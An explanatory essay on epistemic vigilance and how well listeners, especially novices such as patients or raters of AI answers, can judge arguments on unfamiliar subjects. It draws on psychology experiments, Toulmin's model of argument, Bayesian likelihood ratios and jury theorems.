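# Why judging an argument depends on knowing its subject

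## What is it to check a claim against what one already knows?

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental abilities people use to avoid misinformation from others. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) sets out the idea and divides it into two parts. Listeners use one part to judge whether the speaker knows the subject and means well. They use the other, content vigilance, to judge what the speaker says, mostly by comparing it with their background beliefs, meaning whatever they already hold true, correctly or not. A patient listening to a specialist may have very few relevant beliefs to compare the claims with, and so may a person paid to rate an AI system's answers in a field they never studied.

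Listeners need to filter what others tell them because they depend on it so heavily. A speaker wants to produce some effect in her audience, and a falsehood will sometimes do that better than the truth. This is a stronger reason for caution than error is, since, as Sperber and colleagues point out, other people are generally mistaken no more often than we are.

In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, argued that communication lasts only if senders and receivers both gain from it on average. If most messages were useless or harmful, receivers would evolve to ignore them. Chimpanzees, who have little reason to trust one another, generally ignore a human pointing to where something is. Humans take in far more information from others, and Mercier argues that they can do so safely because they check it. He therefore prefers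 the name "open vigilance". Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people move among strangers without fear while keeping half an eye on where everyone is going.

However, this argument requires only that listening pay off on average over a lifetime of messages. A listener could meet that condition and still be quite helpless on particular occasions or over whole subjects. The philosopher Grodniewicz argues in *Effective filtering* that the filtering that accompanies comprehension does not stop a given hearer from believing a piece of false testimony on a particular occasion.

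### The speaker and the content

Judging a speaker means judging her competence and her benevolence, and both vary with the topic. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, one may trust Joan on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Judging people this finely takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions, which they form very fast. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov that the survey describes, people who saw a face for a tenth of a second rated its trustworthiness much as people with unlimited time did (a correlation of .73). These impressions may be unreliable. Detecting lies from a speaker's manner is hard even for people trained to do it. Experience may help. Harkness (2020), reviewing Mercier's work, cites experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trustful participants were also the best at telling whom to trust.

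Some claims can be judged without knowing who made them. Anyone who hears a person say "I am mute" can reject the statement without knowing the speaker. A logical proof can be accepted in the same way. The philosopher Paul Grice noticed that someone who presents a proof expects the audience to accept the conclusion because it follows from the premises, not on her word. Judging a claim by its content, or content vigilance, lets a listener accept a truth from someone he distrusts and reject a falsehood from someone he admires. But most claims are neither self-refuting nor provable on the spot, so the listener has to check them against his beliefs about the world.

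### The plausibility check

Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is only 22. You also believe, much more firmly, that becoming a doctor takes many years of study. You notice that these three claims do not fit together. Either Lucy is wrong about Gil's age or he is not a doctor.

Sperber and colleagues, whose example this is, call the process coherence checking. Mercier calls it plausibility checking, and "plausibility check" is the plainer name. It starts with comprehension. To understand a remark at all, a listener brings to mind a few related beliefs and works out what follows from them together with the new information. Sometimes the result is a new conclusion, sometimes more or less confidence in an old one, and sometimes a contradiction. The check comes almost free with understanding, but it covers only the small set of beliefs that the remark has brought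 to mind. Nobody searches everything they know. Sperber and colleagues accept that the resulting assessment is imperfect and argue that it is worth its low cost. (Reading researchers call the same process validation and have studied it in the laboratory.)

When a claim conflicts with what a listener already believes, his response depends on how firmly he holds the belief and how far he trusts the speaker. If a drunk in the street says there is a white elephant around the corner, most people dismiss the claim. If Gil looks about 22 and says he is 29, most people correct their guess. When the listener is confident in both his own belief and the speaker, he usually has to stop and think about which to give up.

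A small child who doesn't know how long medical training takes can hear that Gil is a doctor and that Gil is 22, understand both statements, and find nothing wrong with them. The child's vigilance has not failed in any obvious sense, because the child lacks one of the beliefs needed to make the statements clash. The same child would do much better with Mercier's example, in the interview *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, of a person who claims to be 200 years old. Even small children find that suspicious, because they already know enough about people and ages.

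In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues that people are not gullible. A review in the New York Journal of Books explains that the book treats plausibility checking as one major mechanism for evaluating claims and reasoning as another. The argument draws on a large body of experiments, which Mercier had reviewed earlier in *How Gullible Are We?* (2017). As Mercier presents it, plausibility checking tests whether a claim fits a person's prior beliefs, not whether it is true. On some subjects, untutored beliefs are reliably wrong. The ground looks flat, for example, so a person who knew no astronomy would readily agree that it is. When a message conflicts with prior beliefs, people usually reject it, according to *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021). Mercier accordingly told 80,000 Hours that the main problem today is that people reject accurate information.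 He said that vaccine-hesitant people have all heard the correct account somewhere.

### When a claim does not fit

If listeners always rejected claims that clashed with their beliefs, they would learn little that surprised them. Speakers can get round this by giving reasons. Sperber and colleagues illustrate this with two friends gossiping in Boston. Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara thinks he has one, but expects Andy to disagree if she simply says so, so she mentions instead that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Whether Andy has noticed the trips himself or takes her word for them, thinking about them makes it easier for him to believe that Steve has a girlfriend in New York.

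Barbara never states the link between the trips and the girlfriend. Andy supplies it from what he knows about why single men travel to the same city again and again. His background knowledge first makes him doubt the claim, and then lets him see how the trips support it. A listener from a society where people travelled only to trade might conclude instead that Steve was selling something.

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade one another and judge attempts at persuasion, and that its use in solitary thought is secondary. Mercier explains in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016) that this theory predicts people will be biased when they produce arguments, because they aim to convince, and lazy, because the other side will point out any weakness. It also predicts that they will be demanding when they evaluate other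 people's arguments, yet objective enough to accept a good one. If listeners insist on good reasons, and good reasons are easier to find for true claims than for false ones, then argument should favor true claims. Mercier writes that argumentation "allows good ideas and sound beliefs to spread".

In the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test an if-then rule, about 10% of people working alone find the answer. Mercier and Sperber report that the figure reached 80% for people working in groups, and transcripts show that most participants changed their minds only once someone had thoroughly convinced them. In another puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but a single group member with the right answer, 5 cents, nearly always wins over the rest. The others can check every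 step of the argument, since a 5-cent ball makes the bat $1.05, the two add up to $1.10, and the difference is a dollar. The puzzle doesn't depend on any fact they lack, so we can learn little from their success about arguments that do.

### The parts of an argument

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided everyday arguments into parts in a way that shows where such facts come in. Suppose someone tells a man with chest pain, "You're not having a heart attack, because your electrocardiogram is normal." (An electrocardiogram is a recording of the heart's electrical activity.) The *claim* is that he is not having a heart attack, and the *reason* is the normal recording. The argument also relies on an unstated rule, roughly that heart attacks disturb the heart's electrical activity and so show up on the recording. Toulmin called such a rule the *warrant*. Andy's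 assumption about Steve's travels was also a warrant, but everyday social knowledge is enough to supply it. The warrant about heart attacks and the evidence for it come from medicine. Toulmin held that the standards for good support differ from field to field.

The patient can ask whether the reason is true, whether it bears on the claim, and whether it is enough.

He may be able to find out whether the reason is true. He probably can't read the recording, but he can ask to see the report or have a second person look at it. In other arguments the reason is something he can observe for himself, such as a fever or a rash.

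Relevance is harder for the patient to judge. He can reject a reason that has nothing to do with hearts, and he can spot some faults of form in any subject. Mercier describes an experiment in which three-year-olds tended to believe a character who said a dog went this way because he had seen it go, over one who gave the circular reason that it went in this direction. Beyond that, the patient is largely guessing. Suppose he hears instead: "It's not your heart, because the pain eased when you took an antacid." This also sounds relevant, because it too has a natural-seeming warrant, that stomach medicine relieves only stomach pain. Doctors know not to rely on that warrant, since heart pain can also ease after an antacid.

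The patient is least able to judge whether the reason is enough. A normal first electrocardiogram makes a heart attack less likely but does not rule it out. Doctors who suspect one repeat the recording and also measure troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases into the blood, often more than once over several hours. The short argument is weak because of what it leaves out, and a patient who has never heard of troponin will not notice the omission. Everything he heard may be true and consistent with what he believes. He then finds no fault when he checks whether the argument is plausible, for the same reason that the child found none in a 22-year-old doctor.

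An argument is sound, in the everyday sense that covers more than formal proofs, if its reasons are true and support its conclusion. The argument from a single recording is unsound, while one from repeated recordings and repeated troponin tests, all normal, would be much closer to sound. A cardiologist can tell the two apart because she is an expert, someone with trained knowledge of the subject. The patient, who lacks that knowledge, is a novice. Whether someone is an expert or a novice depends on the question, so the cardiologist is a novice when her accountant explains a tax rule, and most people are novices on most questions.

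A judge of arguments can make a false acceptance, which is accepting an unsound argument or a wrong answer, or a false rejection, which is rejecting a sound argument or a right answer. The judge's truth advantage is how much more often he accepts sound arguments than unsound ones. Someone who accepts 80 of 100 sound arguments and 30 of 100 unsound ones has a truth advantage of 50 percentage points, while someone who accepts 80 of each has none. If the second judge becomes more suspicious of all arguments and accepts only 20 of each, he makes fewer false acceptances but many more false rejections, and his truth advantage is still zero.

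Mercier and Sperber's theory supports the hope that demanding listeners have, in these terms, a truth advantage well above zero. Their best evidence comes from puzzles whose solutions any listener can verify. The patient with chest pain can be just as demanding and still be unable to tell which of two arguments he should accept. Does vigilance still favour the truth when the listener lacks the relevant beliefs?

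## How does the mind check a claim, and what if it has nothing to check against?

Sperber and colleagues argue that a listener begins to test a claim while still working out what it means. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, by contrast, had proposed in 1991 that a person who understands a claim has already accepted it, and that checking comes afterwards, takes effort and may not happen. If Gilbert was right, knowledge would not reliably protect people from falsehoods, because even a well-informed listener would believe one if distracted before checking it.

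### Accepting first and doubting later

Psychologists call Gilbert's idea the Spinozan model because he took it from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza. He contrasted it with René Descartes's view that people first understand a claim without taking a position on it, and then decide by careful thought whether it is true. The two views predict different mistakes when something interrupts a listener just after he has understood a claim. If Descartes was right, the listener should remain undecided about any claim, true or false, but if Spinoza was right, he should go on believing it and so be wrong when it is false.

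Gilbert, Krull and Malone tested this in 1990 with made-up facts. In one experiment, participants studied invented definitions of foreign words, each followed on screen by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded shortly afterwards and they had to press a key, which took their attention off the label. Later they often called false definitions from these trials true, but the interruption did not lead them to call true ones false. In another experiment, participants who had only speed-read a false statement about an imaginary animal, the glark, were later more likely to say that it was true.

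In 1993 Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone gave people crime reports in which the color of the ink showed which sentences were false. Readers who were short of time or had a second task later recalled some of the false details as true. They also recommended longer prison terms when the false details made the suspect look worse.

In *Thinking is Believing*, Mandelbaum goes further than these experiments and argues that people cannot consider a proposition without believing it. Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, suggest why minds might have evolved this way. Perception is nearly always accurate, so animals lost little by accepting whatever they perceived. Our ancestors needed a way to reject information only once they began to communicate in complicated ways, and the ability they developed still takes effort and attention. Porot and Mandelbaum think that Mercier and Sperber are wrong to treat the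 Spinozan model as a rival, since a listener could accept a claim first and reject it a moment later. But they suspect that people seldom reach the second step. Seeing a fake headline once makes it more believable, even when it comes with a warning, which would be hard to explain if people were always vigilant.

Critics have suggested that Gilbert may have gotten his results only because distracted participants forgot the labels, and people who have forgotten tend to guess "true". Porot and Mandelbaum reply that the studies behind this criticism mostly left out the distracting task, which is the part that matters. They add that a habit of guessing "true" would hardly be better than gullibility. That seems fair as a point about behavior, but it gives up some of the original claim, because someone who guesses that a statement is true need not have believed it when he first read it.

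Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, made a different criticism. They pointed out that Gilbert's participants had no beliefs about glarks, so they had nothing to compare the statements with. Someone who reads a sentence about glarks and then sees the word "false" doesn't learn what glarks are really like. He can only remember the sentence and its label, and if he forgets the label, he still has the sentence. Someone who reads that soft soap is edible doesn't need the label, because he knows enough about soap to work out that the sentence is false.

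### Soap and toothpaste

Richter and colleagues repeated Gilbert's procedure with statements about the real world. They first asked 12 students to judge whether 288 short statements were true and to say how certain they were. They chose some statements that nearly everyone judged correctly and confidently, such as "Perfume contains scents" (true) and "Soft soap is edible" (false). They also chose some on which the students were unsure and evenly split, such as "Krypton is a noble gas" (true) and "Toothpaste contains sulfur" (false).

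A new group of 36 psychology students then studied 96 of the statements. Each statement appeared for a few seconds, followed after a short pause by the word "true" or "false". On half the trials, a tone sounded while the label was on the screen, and the student had to press the space bar as fast as possible. Afterwards, the students answered questions such as "Does perfume contain scents?" under time limits of 1.4 to 2.4 seconds.

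When the students had only weak background beliefs, distraction lowered their accuracy on false statements from 55% to 45%. This is the pattern that Gilbert had found. When they had strong background beliefs, accuracy on false statements fell only from 83% to 79%. Distraction made no reliable difference to true statements of either kind. (The researchers counted late answers as wrong, so 45% doesn't mean that the students did worse than they would have by tossing a coin.)

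The drop from 83% to 79% narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This result, from only 36 participants, is weak evidence that distraction does no harm to people who know the subject. The evidence that it harms them less is stronger, because the difference between the two kinds of statement was significant.

The students could also have done well on soap simply because they already knew that it isn't edible, even if they had forgotten everything about the study phase. Richter and colleagues anticipated this and included statements that the students had not studied. In a second experiment, 38 students saw only familiar statements, without labels, so they had to rely on their own knowledge. They later judged 82% of these statements correctly, whether or not a tone had distracted them, and 73% of statements they had not seen before. It made no difference whether the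 researchers had asked them to remember which statements were true or only to memorize the sentences. This suggests that the students were checking the statements as they read them. But people also read a sentence faster the second time, which would help in a test that counted late answers as wrong.

Richter and colleagues concluded that Gilbert's model still holds where people have little relevant knowledge. Their examples include a lay person reading medical information. Such a reader may learn that the statement "aspirin destroys tooth enamel" is false and later remember it as true, particularly if he was tired or busy when he learned it. The two sides therefore largely agree about listeners who don't know the subject, though they disagree about those who do.

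Unlike a statement about glarks, most real claims seem more or less likely even to someone who has never heard them before. In *Plausibility matters*, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) repeated Gilbert's foreign-word experiment but varied how plausible the statements were. Participants did not show the tendency to remember false statements as true when the statements were implausible, and they seemed to take those as false from the start. A novice therefore has some protection against claims that sound absurd, but much less against false claims that sound reasonable. His sense of what sounds reasonable may also be mistaken, as it was for the patient who thought that an antacid could relieve only stomach pain.

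### Checking without trying to

If checking is part of comprehension, people should do it even when they have no reason to. Richter and colleagues tested this by adapting the Stroop task, in which people name the ink color of a word. They are slow when the word "green" appears in red ink, because they can't help reading it. In the "epistemic Stroop" version, students saw three-word statements one word at a time and had to say whether the last word was spelled correctly. The truth of the statement was irrelevant, but when the spelling was correct, the 32 students took about 893 milliseconds to say "yes" after a false statement and 744 after a true one. It seems they had already begun to respond "no" to the falsehood and had to overcome this before they could say "yes" to the spelling.

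A further experiment with 37 students and faster presentation showed the effect in both directions. Students were slower to say "yes" than "no" after false statements, and slower to say "no" than "yes" after true ones. Richter and colleagues also checked whether the words in the true statements were simply more closely associated than those in the false ones, as "perfume" and "scents" are. They found no such difference using a statistical measure of word association in large collections of text.

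Wiswede, Koranyi and colleagues (2013) doubted this in *Validating the truth of propositions*, noting that deciding whether a spelling is right or wrong may itself put people in a judging frame of mind. In their experiment, participants read simple sentences, half of which contained a negation, and then responded to the word "true" or "false". Some participants also had to judge from time to time whether other sentences were true, while the rest only had to compare sentences. Only those who had been judging truth responded faster when the word matched the truth of the sentence they had just read. In recordings of the brain's electrical activity, false sentences produced a distinctive late signal only in the participants who had been judging truth, while a mismatch between the words in a sentence produced a signal in both groups. Wiswede and colleagues concluded that people process the meanings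 of words automatically but check truth only when their task puts them in that frame of mind.

Later experiments have answered part of this objection. Wertgen and Richter (2020), in *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*, list studies that found the effect when people judged only the color of a word, and one that found it when the task required no evaluation. On balance, people seem to check familiar claims without intending to, though perhaps not in every situation. Even if Wiswede and colleagues are right, someone asked to assess an answer is already in a judging frame of mind, and will probably check the answer if they have the knowledge to do so.

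### What people go by instead

Readers who can't judge a statement by its content can still consider who made it. In *When Does Source Information Help?*, a short conference preprint, Rouet, Ros and colleagues (2020) tested how much readers do this. The researchers gave 102 students statements on 30 topics, including James Bond. Some were plainly true (Bond is an English spy), some plainly false (Bond is a female character), and some uncertain for most students (Bond is an orphan). Each came from either a competent source, such as a producer of spy films, or a less competent one, such as a French wine maker.

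Students were more likely to call a statement true when it came from a competent source. They accepted 70% of uncertain statements from competent sources and 50% from less competent ones. For statements that were plainly true or false, the difference was about 6 percentage points.

When the students had no relevant knowledge to use for content vigilance, they relied on the other part of epistemic vigilance and judged the speaker. This is usually sensible, since a film producer probably knows more about Bond than a wine maker. But the experiment measured only how much the students relied on the source, so it tells us little about whether this made them more accurate. They also had to answer "true" or "false", with no "don't know" option, so the 50% may be mostly guesses.

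Knowledge of the subject also helps people judge the speaker. Wertgen and Richter had people read short stories in which a character with either high or low expertise said something true or something false, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. When the claim was false, readers slowed down more if the expert had said it, and they rated the expert as less credible than the non-expert who had said the same thing. They could judge the expert this way only because they knew that the Pacific is larger. A reader who didn't know that would have had no reason to trust the expert less, and might well have trusted her on the next question too.

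People also compare a new claim with whatever they have already heard about the subject. Richter and the psychologist Johanna Maier describe this in their *two-step model of validation*. The first step is the plausibility check, after which readers give more attention to what seemed plausible and remember it better. In the optional second step, they go back and think hard about information that didn't fit. This takes time, effort and some motivation, and many readers never do it. On an unfamiliar subject, readers may have formed the beliefs they use in the first step only a few minutes earlier.

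Abendroth and Richter (2020), in *Mere plausibility enhances comprehension*, tested this with the question of whether surgeons should use spider silk to repair damaged nerves. They picked the topic because students in a pilot study knew almost nothing about it. In the main experiment, 54 students first watched one of two videos, each under eight minutes long. The videos gave the same facts about spiders and their silk and differed in only seven general statements. For example, one called the properties of the silk "highly useful" for medicine and the other called them "not useful". One concluded that research had compellingly shown that the silk can repair nerves, and the other that research had compellingly shown it can't. Neither gave any evidence for its conclusion.

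The students then read two texts, one for using spider silk and one against, each with three arguments and supporting evidence. Both the students who had seen the favorable video and those who had seen the unfavorable one found the text that agreed with their video more plausible, and they also understood it better. A statistical analysis suggested that they understood it better because it seemed more plausible to them.

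This was a small study, and an analysis of that kind can't fully establish what caused what. It was also reasonable for the students to give some weight to the videos' conclusions, which were attributed to well-respected research institutes. But the two groups differed in what they found plausible even though they had learned the same facts and read the same arguments. To the students, a text that agreed with the video probably just seemed to make sense. When an argument on an unfamiliar subject seems to make sense, the reader may have no way of telling whether that feeling comes from the argument or from something he heard earlier.

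### Knowledge that goes unused

People who know a subject can still accept false claims about it, just as novices can, because they often fail to use what they know. Psychologists call this *knowledge neglect*.

People rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, an effect that researchers have studied since the 1970s. Fazio and colleagues showed in 2015 that this happens even when people know the answer, contrary to what psychologists had long assumed. Participants rated false statements, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots, as truer after seeing them twice, even when they could correctly name the skirt in a separate test. Porot and Mandelbaum take findings like this as evidence that mere exposure to a claim produces belief. A more modest explanation is that a repeated sentence is easier to read and people treat the ease as a sign of truth.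 A somewhat higher rating also doesn't mean that anyone has come to believe the statement.

Stories can have a stronger effect. In another experiment, Fazio and colleagues asked people simple questions, such as which ocean is the largest. Two weeks later, the participants read stories containing plausible errors about some of the same facts, then answered the questions again. Some now gave the wrong answer from the story to questions they had earlier answered correctly.

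The best-known example of knowledge neglect is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know that Noah built the ark. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. If people checked a sentence by recalling the right answer and comparing it with the sentence, anyone who knew about Noah should notice the mistake.

*Detecting Falsehood Relies on Mismatch Detection between Sentence Components* (Weil and Mudrik, 2019) provides evidence that people also check a sentence by whether its parts go together. Participants saw a picture before each sentence and judged whether the sentence was true. A picture of a highway helped them reject "trains run on highways", but a picture of railway tracks didn't, although tracks are the right answer. People apparently reject the sentence because trains and highways don't match, and they may never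 think of tracks. This method is quick and usually works, but it will miss errors whose parts do go together, such as putting Moses on the ark, since both belong to the Old Testament. In the same way, people may find it harder to reject "cows drink milk" than "cows drink juice", though adult cows drink neither.

This seems especially important for errors in specialized subjects. A false statement about the heart may mention arteries, enzymes and blood pressure, and because these terms belong together, even a reader who could have corrected the error if he had stopped to think may miss it. The error may still affect his reading. Wertgen and Richter describe research in which Moses-type errors disrupted reading even when readers failed to detect them.

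<br>

Experts also miss errors. Cantor and Marsh (2017) gave graduate students in biology and history questions that contained errors, some in their own field and some in the other, and told them to watch for mistakes. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, when they were actually searching for gold. The students caught more errors in their own field than in the other, but they still missed some, even when the researchers had bolded and underlined the wrong words.

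Beliefs can also interfere with knowledge. Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, studied claims about disputed issues such as climate change, alternative medicine and vegan diets for children. In one experiment, 84 people read the claims word by word and had to say whether the last word was blue. When a claim went against their beliefs, they were about 60 milliseconds slower to say "yes" if it was false than if it was true. When a claim agreed with their beliefs, its truth made no reliable difference to their speed. The quick check that normally reacts to falsehoods seems to have missed the false claims that fit what people believed.

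A larger experiment with 226 people gave similar results and also tested whether they knew the relevant facts. On average they answered 75% of the factual questions correctly, though each question had only three options, so some of the right answers must have been guesses. The participants then judged directly whether each claim was true. The table shows how often they judged claims to be true, with the difference between true and false claims in the last column.

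| How the claim related to the person's beliefs | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with them | 80% | 47% | 33 points |
| Person was neutral | 69% | 40% | 29 points |
| Went against them | 62% | 31% | 31 points |

People accepted almost half of the false claims that agreed with their beliefs. They also accepted more of the true claims that did, so the difference in the last column, which is the truth advantage applied to single claims, hardly changed. Beliefs affected how willing people were to say "true" but had little effect on how well they could tell true claims from false ones. Knowing the relevant fact reduced errors only modestly.

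Knowledge protects people less reliably than the experiment with soap and toothpaste might suggest. It has to come to mind at the right moment, and it often doesn't, especially when an error sounds right or agrees with what the reader already thinks. But a reader who has the knowledge can still use it if prompted. In research by Brashier and colleagues that Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) describe, participants saw false statements and were told to act as fact-checkers, focusing on whether each one was accurate. This removed the effect of repetition on subjects they knew something about. On subjects they didn't know, repetition made the false statements seem truer by about as much as it did for people who weren't given that instruction.

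## What must a listener know for a sound argument to win?

Psychologists who study groups have long asked when a member with the right answer can convince the rest. In 1986, Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis gave an influential reply. They proposed four conditions under which an answer is *demonstrable*, meaning that someone who has it can show the others that it is correct. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, describe these conditions as necessary and sufficient.

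The group must agree on a system for working out the answer, such as algebra, and have enough information to reach the answer within that system. The member with the right answer must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. The other members must know enough about the system to recognize the right answer when someone proposes it.

The bat-and-ball puzzle meets all four conditions for nearly any group of adults. Everyone accepts arithmetic, the puzzle includes the necessary figures, the explanation takes half a minute, and anyone who can add can follow it. Levine and Smith place algebra problems near the high end of a scale of demonstrability, and mock jury verdicts and attitude questions near the low end. Laughlin found that on mathematical problems, one correct member was usually enough to persuade the group. On vocabulary and general knowledge, that member usually needed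 support from someone else with the same answer. A listener who doesn't know a word can't check its definition, but can notice that two people agree on it.

Demonstrability depends on the audience as well as the question, which a scale like this doesn't show. When a cardiologist explains to a patient with chest pain why he needs repeated troponin tests, the first three conditions may all hold. He accepts medicine as the way to decide, the tests supply the information, and she may explain it patiently. But he can't check the explanation as a colleague could, so if he agrees, it is only because he trusts her.

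The listener doesn't need to know as much as the speaker. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 and 97 do. We should expect argument to work best on puzzles like this, which are hard to solve and easy to check. In medicine, the gap between solving and checking is often smaller. To check that the troponin tests are enough, the patient would have to know how soon the protein rises after an injury and what else can raise it, which is much of what the cardiologist used to choose the tests.

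Aramovich and Larson (2013) point out in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups* that researchers often credit a group's success to correct members showing the others how to solve the problem, as Laughlin and Ellis describe, but that few studies had watched groups to see whether this happens. *Acceptance of Uncommon Information into Group Discussion* (1996) gave groups of four a familiar or an unfamiliar issue to discuss. Familiarity mattered in combination with other factors, including whether the groups could get a written summary of the facts. Listeners also have other motives. The business researcher Nate Meikle, quoted in Niccum (2022), says that a team member may want the right answer but also want to please the boss.

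To "recognize" a right answer must mean being more likely to accept it than a wrong one, because a listener who accepts every answer will also accept the right one.

### Argument strength as a ratio

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, explain how to weigh evidence with the example of a new pregnancy test. Its makers try it on many women and wait to see which of them are pregnant. They then know how often the test is positive for women who are pregnant and how often it is positive for women who are not. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how informative a positive result is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

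posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds one would give before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds one should give after seeing it. A test that came out positive equally often for both groups would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so its result would not change the odds.

In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) treat the reason someone gives as evidence and the conclusion as a hypothesis. An argument is strong if the reason is much more likely to hold when the conclusion is true than when it is false. They use this idea to show that many classical fallacies, such as arguing from ignorance, can be weak or strong depending on their content.

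The argument "Nobody has found that this drug does any harm, so it is safe" depends on whether anyone has looked. If fifty careful trials have looked for harm, finding none is what we would expect if the drug were safe and would be surprising if it were dangerous. If nobody has looked, we would expect no finding either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The argument has the same wording and form in both cases, so a listener has to know about the trials to tell them apart.

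The patient with chest pain is in a similar position. How far a normal recording should reassure him depends on how often people having a heart attack have a normal first recording, compared with people who are not. He knows neither figure. In Toulmin's terms, he lacks the warrant, and the Bayesian account shows that he needs both a rough rule linking heart attacks to electrical activity and some idea of how often that rule fails.

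In an earlier article, Hahn and Oaksford argued that a theory of this kind can justify finding some arguments more convincing than others. But the listener has to supply the probabilities, and if his are badly wrong, he can follow the formula perfectly and end up confident in something false. This limits the theory's use as a guide for novices, who lack the knowledge to estimate the probabilities well.

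### The expert's check and the novice's

The same arithmetic applies to a judge of arguments if we treat the judge as the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert's plausibility check passes 90% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones, while a novice's passes 80% of both. Each hears 200 arguments, half of them sound.

The expert accepts 90 sound arguments and 20 unsound ones, so about 82% of the arguments she accepts are sound. In the formula, even odds times 0.9/0.2 gives odds of 4.5 to 1. The novice accepts 80 of each, so half of the arguments he accepts are sound. His likelihood ratio is 1, so checking an argument doesn't help him tell whether it is sound.

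The truth advantage is the difference between the same two rates:

truth advantage = P(accept | sound) − P(accept | unsound)

Here P(accept | sound) is the probability that the judge accepts a sound argument. The expert's truth advantage is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the novice's is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

A novice who cannot tell sound arguments from unsound ones would not get better at it by being stricter with both. Reading more slowly or asking for further reasons will help him only if it reveals a difference between them that he can notice.

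A judge who knows something about the subject can have a high likelihood ratio but a small truth advantage. A very strict expert who passed 9% of sound arguments and 2% of unsound ones would still have a likelihood ratio of 4.5, so the arguments she accepted would be as trustworthy as before. But her truth advantage, the difference between those two rates, would be only 0.07 because she would reject nearly all the sound arguments.

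How often a judge is right to accept an argument also depends on how many of the arguments he hears are sound. If nine in ten are, then 90% of those the novice accepts will be sound, and he might easily credit his own judgment even though his check contributes nothing. If only one in ten is sound, the figure falls to 10%. Even for the expert, whose check multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 4.5, the odds would then be only 1 to 2, so a third of the arguments she accepted would be sound. Mercier's point that communication must be beneficial on average gives some reason to expect favorable odds in ordinary life, but not on every subject.

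Setting the novice's two rates exactly equal is a simplification. Most people can spot a circular argument or an absurd claim on any subject, so their truth advantage should be somewhat above zero. It could be below zero where novices' beliefs are reliably wrong, as when people think the Earth is flat because the ground looks flat. The expert's figures may also overstate accuracy, since people often fail to use what they know. The next section covers experiments that measured how accurate novices are.

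The example also assumes the two rates are the same wherever the arguments come from. If someone tries many arguments on a judge and keeps the ones that pass, the unsound arguments that remain will be those the judge is worst at catching.

### Judges who vote

Often several people judge the same answers and the majority decides. Suppose each judge compares a right answer with a wrong one, and judges who know the subject pick the right one 90% of the time. The others pick it only 40% of the time, less often than if they tossed a coin, because the wrong answer is written more clearly or sounds more confident.

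If a share *k* of the judges know the subject, the expected share of votes for the right answer is

0.9*k* + 0.4(1 − *k*) = 0.4 + 0.5*k*

This is more than one half only if *k* is more than 0.2, so more than a fifth of the judges have to know the subject for the votes to favor the right answer. More generally, if knowledgeable judges are right with probability *a* and the others with probability *b*, where *a* is above one half and *b* is not, the break-even share is (0.5 − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). The table gives this share for several values of *a* and *b*.

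| How often the other judges are right | Break-even share if knowledgeable judges are right 90% of the time | Break-even share if they are right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 45% | 11% | 20% |
| 40% | 20% | 33% |
| 30% | 33% | 50% |
| 20% | 43% | 60% |

Even a few judges who know the subject will shift the vote toward the right answer when the others are only guessing, because the guesses tend to cancel out. Ignorance does much more damage when it leads people to make the same mistake.

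The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when asking more people helps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, his theorem assumes that voters are right or wrong independently and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The probability that the majority is right then rises as the group grows, approaching certainty. With 11 judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time.

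The same mathematics works in reverse when each judge is right less than half the time. For 11 judges who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only if at least six of them are, and the probability of that is

Σ C(11, *i*) × 0.4^*i* × 0.6^(11−*i*), summed from *i* = 6 to 11, ≈ 0.25

C(11, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* judges are right. A single judge would be right 40% of the time, which is more often than the majority of 11. With 101 such judges, the majority would be right only about 2% of the time.

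Even when adding judges helps, many may be needed to make up for a lack of knowledge. It takes about 40 judges who are each right 60% of the time to match one who is right 90% of the time.

The assumption that votes are independent rarely holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that votes can be correlated even if the voters never communicate, because they share influences such as evidence, concepts, or a noisy room. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this happens in many expert panels and arguably in all courtroom cases. It will also happen when judges all read the same two answers.

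Suppose the 40% figure is an average over two kinds of question. On half of the questions the right answer also reads well, and judges who don't know the subject pick it 70% of the time. On the other half the wrong answer is very attractive, and they pick the right one only 10% of the time. A majority of 11 judges will then be right on about 92% of the easier questions and almost none of the misleading ones, or 46% overall, compared with 25% in the simple calculation. But adding judges can never raise the overall figure above 50%, because a very large group will be right on all the easier questions and wrong on all the misleading ones.

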